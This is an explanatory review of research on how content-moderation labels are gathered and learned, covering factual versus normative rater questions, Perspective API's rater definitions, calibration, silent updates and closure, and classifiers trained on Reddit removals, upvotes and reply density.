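Even when a rule is written down, a company can ask raters about it in two ways. It can ask whether a comment contains obscene language and have software mark obscene comments as violations. Or it can show raters the rule against obscene language and ask whether the comment breaks it. Logically, both methods should find the same violations.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they do not. The researchers invented four simple codes, each forbidding three features. An item broke a code if it had any of the three.

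| Material | Forbidden features | Average gap between the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing (an office or school dress code) | Much bare skin; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| Photographs of meals (a school food policy) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Photographs of dogs (an apartment building's pet code) | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | About 20 points |
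| Online comments (a forum's guidelines) | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

There were 2,000 items of each type. For each item, 20 people answered the factual question, which meant saying yes or no to each of the three features without seeing the rule. Whenever someone ticked at least one, the researchers counted that person as finding a violation. Another 20 people answered the normative question. They read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual condition "descriptive", but the word has a different meaning there than in Röttger's scheme. In their view, even Röttger's prescriptive question is factual, since it asks what a post is and not whether its author broke a rule.)

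The gap in the table is the average absolute difference, across items, between the shares of people who found a violation under each question. People usually found more violations under the factual question. On average, the share who found one was 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. People also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they had not seen the rule.

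The answers to the two questions differed significantly for 38% of all meals and 63% of contentious meals. A meal counted as contentious if at least a fifth of the people who answered the factual question disagreed with the rest.

People who saw the rule may have answered differently because they knew more about the situation, since an outfit may seem revealing for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers asked a third group the factual question and told them the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from those to the normative question on all four types of material. On smaller samples, neither the order in which people judged the violation and the features nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference.

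### Why the models judged more harshly than people

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained one set of classifiers on the factual labels and another on the normative labels. They tested both on new items, using people's answers to the normative question as the correct ones. For all four types of material, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often.

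Suppose 60% of raters say that a comment contains obscene language, but only 45% say that it breaks a rule against obscene language. Training moves a classifier's score towards the share of raters who said yes, so comments like this one will score about 0.60 if the classifier is trained on factual labels and about 0.45 if it is trained on normative labels. At a threshold of 0.5, the first classifier removes the comment and the second leaves it up. The first has correctly learned how people answer the factual question, but a platform that uses it to enforce the rule will be harsher than the raters would be.

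Raising the threshold would fix only part of this. For comments, the average gap was about 10 points regardless of direction, but under 8 points when opposite differences cancelled out. The normative answers were therefore harsher for some comments, and a higher threshold would worsen the mistakes on those comments.

The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. On the comments, replacing the small text model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model but switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. However, the comment results varied a lot between training runs, and the gap in accuracy was not statistically significant in every test.

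The reason people were more lenient when they judged violations is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong answer to a factual question only misdescribes the world, while wrongly declaring a violation could harm somebody. Under the expected-cost formula for thresholds, a rater who considers a wrongful finding twice as bad as a miss will call a comment a violation only when she is more than 67% sure. If she is 60% sure that a comment is obscene, she will say yes to the factual question but will not call the comment a violation. If this explanation is right, normative labels already include some caution about wrongful removal, and a platform that trains on them and also raises its threshold for the same reason may be counting that caution twice.

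The method of combining the factual answers may also have added violations. If a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each of three features, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong tick is 27%. This cannot fully explain the difference, because people also ticked nearly all the individual features more often under the factual question.

### How far the result carries to real moderation

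The evidence is weakest for comments, the material closest to moderation. Only 3.5% of comments got answers to the two questions that differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone could produce up to about 5% even if the wording had no effect. The evidence for an effect on comments therefore comes from the average shift across all 2,000, which is too consistent to be chance, and from a comparison with the people who were told the purpose was to find "respectful" comments. In that comparison, about 10% of comments differed significantly.

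The setting was also artificial. The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the tests left out the harmless posts that make up most real traffic. The raters were crowd workers in the United States and Canada, and no one's post was removed because of their answers. Professional moderators know that their decisions have consequences, which might make them even more cautious, but their training and long guidelines might bring their factual and normative answers closer together.

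Small changes in layout can shift ratings about as much as the factual question did for comments. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five arrangements of the questions. When both questions were on one screen, people found hate speech 26.8% of the time. When people checked all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%. Each question got fewer positive answers when it came in the second pass than when it came in the first, perhaps because people were tired.

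Kern and colleagues also trained a classifier on the ratings from each arrangement, and these classifiers gave different predictions for the same tweets. But each classifier did no better on ratings from its own arrangement than on ratings from the others, so the classifiers do not seem to have learned five distinct standards. Balagopalan's two groups also saw different screens, which might account for some of the gap on comments.

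With real comments, the gap can be much larger when the two questions have less in common. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants rated how toxic each comment was, whether they personally would want to see it, and whether any platform should allow it. They wanted to avoid seeing only 37% of the comments they rated at least "slightly toxic". When they did want to avoid a comment, they thought platforms should ban it about 70% of the time. These figures suggest that people wanted to both avoid and ban only about a quarter of the comments they found at least slightly toxic. About 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic".

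A platform that deletes whatever raters call toxic would therefore remove a lot of content that the same raters would leave up. It could reduce the problem by removing only content with high toxicity ratings, but asking raters directly whether content should be removed would be more reliable.

Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" after a pilot in which they asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults, compared with about 43% for "offensive". Profanity was mentioned by 21% of those asked about "offensive" and 12% of those asked about "hateful". With only about 75 people per word, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but "toxic" drew the broadest range of answers.

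### Perspective API: one definition for the public, another for raters

Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017, is a widely used system that relies on raters' answers to a loosely worded question. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related attributes, such as insults and threats. Balagopalan and colleagues cite it as an example of factual labels in a system that people use to enforce rules.

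Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) used the same definition in their research for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*. But Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, found rater instructions in Jigsaw's public files that described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while raters could apply the label if either was true. The instructions also weakened "likely" to "somewhat likely".

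A rater following the instructions could call the cyclist's reply toxic because "idiot" is a rude word. The reply is not toxic by the public definition, because the man would not leave the forum over a joke from an old friend. The wider wording also covers polite comments that make a newcomer feel unwelcome.

The difference could be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 60 are likely to drive people away, and 40 are both. The public definition would cover only the 40 that are both, while the rating instructions would cover the 120 that are either. These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be smaller if raters read the instructions loosely. Hartmann and colleagues compare the two wordings but do not measure how many labels would change.

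Raters also had to predict how other people would react, which is difficult to do from a single comment. Rieder and Skop report that at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw then combined their answers into a single label. In Röttger's terms, this was close to the middle ground, because raters got a short definition and eight examples, far less than detailed guidelines, and the single label hid their disagreements.

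The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful, because some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty but others stay to argue. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study that found toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies.

Jigsaw also offered classifiers based on a very different question. The *New York Times* shared 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions and reasons. According to Rieder and Skop, one of the resulting scores estimated how likely those moderators were to reject a comment. Their decisions are normative labels that apply their own publication's standard, which covered incoherent and insubstantial comments as well as abusive ones. Other news sites also used this score, and so adopted the newspaper's standards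 for both quality and abuse.

### What the scores meant

Perspective scored each comment on its own, as its raters had. It therefore gave "You absolute idiot" the same score whether it was said between friends, said between strangers, or quoted in a complaint about the insult. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) found that raters judged more comments to be toxic, not fewer, when they could see the context. A harmless-looking "Go back where you came from" could be an attack or a joke about a missed train, depending on the previous message. A classifier that sees only the comment will flag some harmless comments and miss some toxic ones.

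Jigsaw calibrated its scores on a test set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. As with Twitter's training set, this makes the scores too high for ordinary traffic, where toxic comments are much rarer. If 2% of a website's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has only about a 7.5% chance of being toxic, even if the score was accurate on the test set. Website owners who read the scores as probabilities would have removed many permitted comments. Researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without explaining why.

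The scores did not closely match readers' opinions either. Only half of the participants in Kumar's survey agreed with Perspective on comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic.

### A standard that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to keep up with new slurs and try to fix known faults. Users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update.

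In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The dataset's creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, though their own counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

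Part of this fall may come from how the creators chose the collection's sentences. They picked equal numbers from four bands of Perspective scores, although high scores are rare on the web. The top band would therefore have included many sentences that the old version had overrated. A new version with different faults would score many of them lower, even if it were no more lenient overall.

Scores also fell for text that nobody had picked in this way. One paper presented a method for making language models less toxic and measured toxicity by the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt. These highest scores averaged 33.2% in the paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs only months after its publication. The scores of competing methods changed by different amounts, so researchers could not correct old results by subtracting a fixed number.

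The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford researchers, had ranked 37 models partly by how often Perspective scored their outputs as toxic. After only about six months of HELM's operation, rescoring the same outputs changed the ranks of 24 models on this measure. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

Similarly, a forum that deleted every comment scoring above 0.75 could have kept that threshold for years and still gradually become more tolerant in what it removed, without its moderators deciding to. The forum could have detected this by saving a few hundred comments and rescoring them every month.

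### Research use and closure

Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and by the end it covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, a 2021 figure from Jigsaw that Hartmann and colleagues cite. They also reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied it:

| How the papers used Perspective | Number |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
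| To grade or probe language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

Some researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility, without explaining why it should work. Asking whether a comment is toxic is different from asking whether it is hateful or uncivil, so the answers can differ. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which people marked uncivil tweets by members of the US Congress. No threshold on Perspective's scores identified those tweets with an F1 above 0.33.

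Using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model causes another problem. If Perspective wrongly scores a kind of harmless text as toxic, filtering removes that text from the training data. The model then produces less of it and gets a better toxicity grade because of the tool's mistake. In a related warning, Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that developers can easily remove too much when they filter training data, and that this can bias the model because toxic language often appears alongside discussion of identity.

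Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. The company explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems. It will not help users move to another service. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to rescore old text, the remedy Pozzobon and colleagues recommended for the silent updates. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and its guidelines for raters.

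Much of this criticism is possible only because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published rating instructions, technical documentation and advice on thresholds, and it told users not to let the software moderate without people. It reported that its classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain identities, and then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, it also released the individual ratings behind a large set of news-site comments, so researchers can see how raters disagreed as well as the combined label. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than commercial rivals that outsiders cannot examine.

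Jigsaw did not reveal who its raters were or exactly which comments made up its main training set, so outsiders can measure many of the classifier's faults but cannot trace them to their causes.

After the service closes, sites that switch to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, will still rely on Jigsaw's concept of a toxic comment, because Detoxify was trained on the data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. They will at least be able to keep one version of the model for as long as they like.

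## Can a community's standard be recovered from what it removes and upvotes?

Hiring raters costs money, and their answers depend on the wording of the question. A community that has run for years already has a record of its judgements in the comments its moderators removed and the votes its members cast on the others. Models trained on this record can predict removals fairly well and upvotes less well, but neither removals nor upvotes exactly match the community's standard.

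Most of this research uses Reddit, where anyone can start a community, called a subreddit, on any subject. Subreddit names begin with "r/", as in r/science.

### Reddit's hidden rules

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 popular subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017, to work out what the moderators were enforcing. About half of all subreddits had no written rules of their own at the time. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so the researchers saved every comment as it appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down.

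They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment. This gave them a guess at what r/science would have done with a comment from a basketball forum. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, and worked out by reading what the comments in each group had in common. They found norms at three scales:

- Macro norms hold across most of Reddit. They forbid personal attacks, misogyny, racism and homophobia, but also criticism of moderators and controversial views about Donald Trump.
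- Meso norms hold in some groups of subreddits. Some forbid personal anecdotes, and some forbid comments that only say thank you.
- Micro norms belong to a single subreddit. On r/AskScience, for example, moderators remove comments that explain new discoveries with high-school science.

Most of these norms did not match any written rule. A newcomer would probably not guess that moderators might delete a thank-you, so the removals contain information that members could not have looked up.

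However, the norms rest on the classifiers' predictions about comments that most moderators never saw. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) derives the macro norms from comments that the classifiers for at least 85 of the 100 subreddits would have removed. If many classifiers share a fault, such as flagging any mention of a certain politician, the fault will look like a Reddit-wide norm. The data also combine removals by people with removals by AutoModerator, a bot that moderators can set to delete comments containing listed words. Some apparent norms may therefore reflect popular word lists.

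### Borrowing decisions and citing rules

Chandrasekharan and three co-authors then interviewed 11 moderators about what existing tools lacked and built *Crossmod* (2019), a moderation tool that combines classifiers trained on many communities' past decisions. They tested it on simulated live conversations from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers. A new forum with no removals of its own could use such a tool to catch what most communities would remove, but the tool would not help with norms that only the forum's own members share.

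Moderators often remove comments without giving a reason, so Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, looked for cases where a moderator had replied to the removed comment and cited a rule by its number or exact words. Their dataset, NormVio, contains about 20,000 of these removed comments and 32,000 comments that stayed up in the same discussions. They sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam and off-topic posting. Only 55% of the removals were for incivility or hate speech, which most research tries to detect. Perspective API missed 42% of all violations, even with a threshold tuned for each type of rule.

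Putting the subreddit's name in front of the comment improved the classifiers for every type of rule, and the best version reached an F1 of 0.79. Part of this gain came from better predicting which rule moderators would cite, rather than whether a comment was acceptable. For instance, a moderator of r/classicwow, a video game forum, removed a comment containing "you stupid idiot" for incivility. The harassment classifier also flagged the comment, but stopped when the subreddit's name was added, probably because r/classicwow has no separate rule against harassment. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms for harassment, and 106 of these were comments that moderators had removed for incivility.

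NormVio is also a poor guide to unwritten standards, because it includes only removals that a moderator tied to a written rule. It also has very little data on most communities. *CPL-NoViD* (2023), a later study of the same conversations, counts 2,310 subreddits, or about nine removals each on average.

### Finding the phrases that predict removal

A classifier can predict removals without showing which words matter. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained one that can score any phrase by itself. They used the same 2016–17 removals, added an equal number of comments that had stayed up, and trained a model for each subreddit in four steps:

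1. Cut a random stretch of words out of a comment. This makes two pieces, the stretch itself and the rest of the comment with a marker in the gap.
2. Have the model read each piece separately and give it two scores, one for "remove" and one for "keep".
3. Add the scores of the two pieces and convert the totals into a probability of removal.
4. Compare this probability with what moderators did to the whole comment, and adjust the model.

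If d is a piece's "remove" score minus its "keep" score, the prediction is

P(removed) = sigmoid(d₁ + d₂)

Suppose the comment "You asked a stupid question" is split into "You asked a" and "stupid question". If "stupid question" has a d of 1.5 and "You asked a" has a d of −0.5, they add up to 1, and the predicted chance of removal is sigmoid(1), or 73%. The model scores each piece separately, so the evidence for removal has to be reflected in the score of the piece that contains it. After training, the researchers can enter "stupid question" alone and get sigmoid(1.5), or 82%. They can do this for thousands of phrases in every subreddit's model to build a table that shows where communities differ.

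To check that the phrase scores reflected real decisions, Kim and colleagues tested several models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits:

| Model | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Split-text model, reading two pieces | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Split-text model, reading three words at a time | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 60 subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
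| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the name and the official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Splitting the text barely reduced accuracy. Training on each community's own decisions raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, so the subreddits seem to enforce different standards. The F1 scores make the weaker models look better than they are. If half the test comments were removals, as in the rest of the dataset, a program that flagged every comment would have an F1 of 0.67, about the same as ChatGPT with the rules. ChatGPT's AUROC was only slightly better than chance.

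### Did the official rules help?

ChatGPT did slightly worse with the rules than without them. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons: most removals are for things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable, and the written rules often don't show how moderators apply them.

The drop from 0.70 to 0.68 may also be due to differences between the prompts. When ChatGPT was given only the community's name, it had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but when it was given the rules, it had to say whether they prohibited the comment. As with human raters, a model could reasonably answer yes to one question and no to the other. The rules may also have differed from those in force when the comments were removed, because the researchers took the current rules from Reddit's official interface and the removals were about eight years old. The drop is therefore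 weak evidence that written rules are useless.

In the five communities that Kim and colleagues picked out because BERT did much better than ChatGPT, the rules helped every time:

| Subreddit | BERT | ChatGPT with name | ChatGPT with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/churning | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| r/DIY | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| r/Games | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

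Members of r/fantasyfootball manage imaginary teams of real players. The phrases that best predicted removal there included "thinking about starting" and "should I use", which people write when they want advice about their own team. Moderators were probably enforcing the subreddit's rule against "individual threads of any kind specific to your team or league". The questions aren't rude, so little in them would have led ChatGPT to predict their removal.

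The classifier has learned only part of this rule. The same question may be welcome in an advice thread, but the data do not show which thread a comment came from. BERT can score 0.82 just by recognising the questions. If the moderators opened a new advice thread, the classifier might flag everything in it.

Kim and colleagues also found criteria that were harder to connect to any rule. On r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted removal. The researchers read the comments and found that many criticised the companies. They suspect that moderators thought these complaints added nothing to the discussion. Place names such as "Utah" also predicted removal there, apparently because the moderators were strict about staying on topic.

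### When the model learns the wrong lesson

A phrase can predict removal without being the reason for it. In 12 subreddits, the word "mod", short for moderator, had a removal score above 0.9. To test whether the classifiers were reacting to the word itself, Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50.

The researchers suggest that many communities may not tolerate discussion of moderators. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod". But half the comments in the dataset had been removed, whereas Kim and colleagues put the share on Reddit at about 5%. Adjusting for this difference lowers a 90% removal rate to about 32%, so even in some of these communities moderators may have left most such comments up, and a classifier that flags all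 of them would flag far more than the moderators removed.

The cyclist's "You absolute idiot. Never change" would probably also get a high removal score. Phrases such as "you are an idiot" belonged to a group with an average removal score of 0.84, the highest of any type of personal attack. Like Perspective, the models aren't given the conversation or the history between the two people.

### What removals miss

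Moderators never see most of what people post. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how many violations moderators miss. They trained a classifier on the removals of each of 97 subreddits and ran all 97 classifiers on random samples of comments that were still up. Crowd workers who had passed a test on the task checked some of the comments that at least 80 classifiers had flagged, judging whether each broke any of eight macro norms. The researchers estimated the total from these judgments and allowed for violations among unflagged comments, about 1% of which broke a norm in their checks.

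| | 2016–17 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining comments that broke a norm | 6.25% | 4.28% |
| Share of violating comments that moderators had removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |

In 2016–17, the period most studies in this field cover, moderators left up about 20 violating comments for every one they removed. They removed about 35% of links to pornography but only 4% of inflammatory political claims.

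Some of these comments may have stayed up because the community accepted them. The crowd workers applied the same norms everywhere, although some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments. But subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left up, which suggests that some stayed up because moderators lacked time. The NormVio paper acknowledges that its "unremoved" comments may include violations that moderators missed.

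What a classifier learns depends on how moderators miss things. For any type of comment,

P(removed) = P(breaks the standard) × P(moderators remove it, if it does)

If moderators catch a random 5% of all violations, a classifier trained on their removals will give scores that are far too low, but it will still rank worse comments above better ones, so a platform can compensate by lowering its removal threshold. Uneven detection, where some types of violation are caught more often than others, is a much worse problem. Suppose a word filter deletes 90% of comments containing a certain slur, while moderators notice only 5% of cruel remarks in polite language. Even if the community considers both equally unacceptable, the classifier will score the comments with the slur at 0.90 and the polite ones at 0.05, and no single threshold can correct the difference.

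A community could get better data by saving its moderators' approvals. When a member reports a comment, moderators can remove it or approve it. An approval shows that a moderator looked at the comment and accepted it, which is much stronger evidence than the comment still being up. The approved comments would also be borderline, because a member objected to them.

### Predicting upvotes

Votes come from many more people than removals do, and they can show what a community likes as well as what it forbids. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict votes, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/socialism. Half the comments were in the top 5% of their subreddit by score (upvotes minus downvotes), and half were in the bottom 70%. The dataset excludes comments in between to make the two groups easier to tell apart.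 It also excludes removed comments, so the test is about popularity among comments that were allowed to stay.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on each subreddit | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on all 15 together | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned, with the comment being answered | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, trained earlier on Reddit votes in general | 0.59 |
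| GPT-5-mini, prompted, best result | 0.57 |
| Toxicity score, inverted | 0.45 |

Ranking comments from least to most toxic was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the popular ones, which suggests that communities don't simply prefer inoffensive comments. A forum that used a toxicity classifier to choose which comments to promote would therefore do no better than picking them at random.

Communities also upvoted different things. Supportive language and talk about oneself predicted a high score in the advice subreddits but a lower one in the science subreddits. Yet training a separate ModernBERT on each subreddit improved AUROC by only 0.01 over training one on all of them, while the equivalent gain for removals was 0.10. Perhaps communities differ more in what they remove than in what they upvote. But VASTU's separate models were trained on at most 4,000 comments each, while Kim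 and colleagues typically had about 18,000, so the smaller datasets may have hidden some local differences.

The comparison with prompted models is less fair than it looks in the table. GPT-4o answered only "high" or "low", so its AUROC is the average of the share of popular comments it called high and the share of unpopular ones it called low. ModernBERT's graded scores can also raise its AUROC by ranking comments correctly within the "high" and "low" groups. But the fine-tuned Gemma model also gave one-word answers, and it beat GPT-4o by 0.09 despite being far smaller, so training on the community's votes does seem to help.

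Goyal and colleagues also report that models with simple prompts rejected over 80% of the popular comments. They attribute this to a generic idea of quality that penalises short answers, jokes and swearing, and found many such mistakes when they read GPT-4o's explanations. But the prompt asked whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes, and did not mention that half the test comments were. A model that answered the question literally would say "low" nearly every time, so at least some of the apparent strictness comes from the question.

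### What a vote measures

A comment's score depends on timing and visibility as well as approval, and the models in VASTU had no information about the first two. Some comments in the bottom 70% may have been excellent answers posted after most readers had left. This limits how well anyone could predict scores from the text alone, and the study has no human baseline to show where that limit is. An AUROC of 0.74 could therefore mean that the model has learned little about what the community likes, or that it does nearly as well as a regular member would.

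A high score also does not show that a comment is acceptable. Park, Seering and Bernstein found that violating comments still on Reddit in 2016–17 had an average score of 7.3, compared with 10.3 for comments in general. They drew as many direct replies as other comments, about two each. Reply counts would therefore not help a platform recognize these violations, and a platform that treated any positive score as acceptance would learn to allow many of them.

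Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, built a tool that shows moderators a model's prediction of how well the community will receive a comment. Five moderators tried it, four of them with at least six years of experience. They used mismatches between the prediction and the actual votes to find good comments that people had overlooked, then judged for themselves which to encourage. The model doesn't have to be right about the community's standard for this use, because a moderator checks each suggestion.

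### Old comments and older models

The hidden-rules research, Kim's study and VASTU all use comments from 2016 and early 2017, mainly because researchers had already collected the removals for that period. The period includes Donald Trump's first election, and in Kim's models the word "Trump" had an average removal score of 0.79 across subreddits and 1.00 on r/Games. A forum that installed one of these classifiers today would judge comments by the standards of moderators who were tired of the 2016 campaign.

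The fine-tuned models had an advantage because their training and test comments came from the same months. Nobody tested whether a classifier trained on one year's decisions could predict the next year's. Each test set was also half removed comments or half popular ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how many of a classifier's flags would be right in ordinary traffic.

The prompted models are also old. The newest in VASTU is GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated either test with the much stronger models released since. These studies also gave prompted models little to learn from. The VASTU prompts included at most three examples from the community, while a current model could read hundreds of past decisions before judging a new comment. The results therefore show that examples from the community are valuable, but not that a platform must supply them through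 fine-tuning.

### Treating typical replies as preferred

Some communities have no usable votes or removals. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from the replies alone. They assume that a community discourages what it dislikes, so over time the remaining replies cluster around what it accepts. A new reply that resembles many existing ones should then be more acceptable than one that resembles few.

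To measure resemblance, they convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. For a new post, they find the 150 most similar past posts and take the replies to them. The score of a candidate reply x is its kernel density, which is high if many of those replies are nearby:

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

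Here k is the number of past replies, xⱼ is the position of each one, and ‖x − xⱼ‖ is its distance from the candidate. The width σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. If σ is 1 and there are three past replies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the terms are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, and the density is 0.54. A candidate at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has a density of 0.09. The method treats the first candidate as preferred, which gives a preference pair without asking anyone to choose between them. Gerard and Volkova then use such pairs to train a language model to write replies for the community.

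They first checked the density score on pairs of Reddit replies where votes showed which one the community preferred. The table gives how often the preferred reply had the higher density, next to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human preferences. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Subreddit | Density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.75 |
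| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On average, density was right 64% of the time, which is respectable for a method that uses no labels, and the supervised model was right 72% of the time. Density came closest to the supervised model on r/askhistorians, but that subreddit had only 164 test pairs, so the gap of 0.02 could easily be chance.

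It is less clear what the density score measures. Gerard and Volkova describe it as closeness to what the community accepts, but in this test the past replies included both the preferred and the rejected reply from every training pair, so the score was calculated without information about which replies the community had liked. It measured how typical a reply was of all replies to similar posts. Typical replies may win more votes because they are on topic and of normal length, and Gerard and Volkova did not compare density with a simple measure such as length.

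A bias towards certain kinds of reply could by itself explain why density was more accurate when the votes were more lopsided, although Gerard and Volkova argue otherwise. When one reply gets nearly all the votes, the other is often plainly bad, and almost any rough measure of quality will pick the right one. A better test would calculate density twice, once from well-received replies and once from poorly received ones. If the first predicted votes much better than the second, the score would reflect approval as well as typicality.

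This matters for moderation because what is typical in a community can differ from what is acceptable there. In a forum where insults are common, an insult would have a high density, and an unusually good answer might have a low one.

### Accepted but harmful

Gerard and Volkova applied the method to support communities for people with eating disorders, where asking members to rate replies could cause distress, and to Russian-language groups that discuss armed conflict. They used language models as judges, and on a sample these judges agreed with the majority of human experts 78% of the time. The judges preferred replies produced with the method to those of a model fine-tuned on the same community's text in 54–58% of comparisons, a small but consistent advantage.

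The judges assessed whether replies were relevant (fitted the context) and authentic (sounded like the community), but not whether they would help the person who received them. In an eating-disorder forum, a reply that encourages someone to keep restricting food could be typical, popular and authentic, and still make that person more ill. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method will reproduce a community's harmful norms and misinformation, and that people who have left or who only read have no influence on it.

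The method can also fail when no candidate resembles the community's past replies. In one discussion of the safety of a weight-loss drug from specialist pharmacies, it ranked two machine-written replies and preferred an irrelevant sentence explaining the keto diet to a reply that was at least about the drug. Neither was close to anything the community had written, so the ranking was essentially arbitrary, but training would still have used it as a preference. Gerard and Volkova consider the method unsuitable for a whole platform and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need human supervision.

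Even a norm that is good for people can be misapplied. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They identified the communities' norms from written rules, earlier research and a comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, then checked whether GPT-4's replies followed those norms. About 60% of its replies offered reassurance, as the norms recommend, but experts found that some replies gave people in distress too much validation and others too little. A moderator who checked only for reassurance would have approved the replies that gave too much validation.

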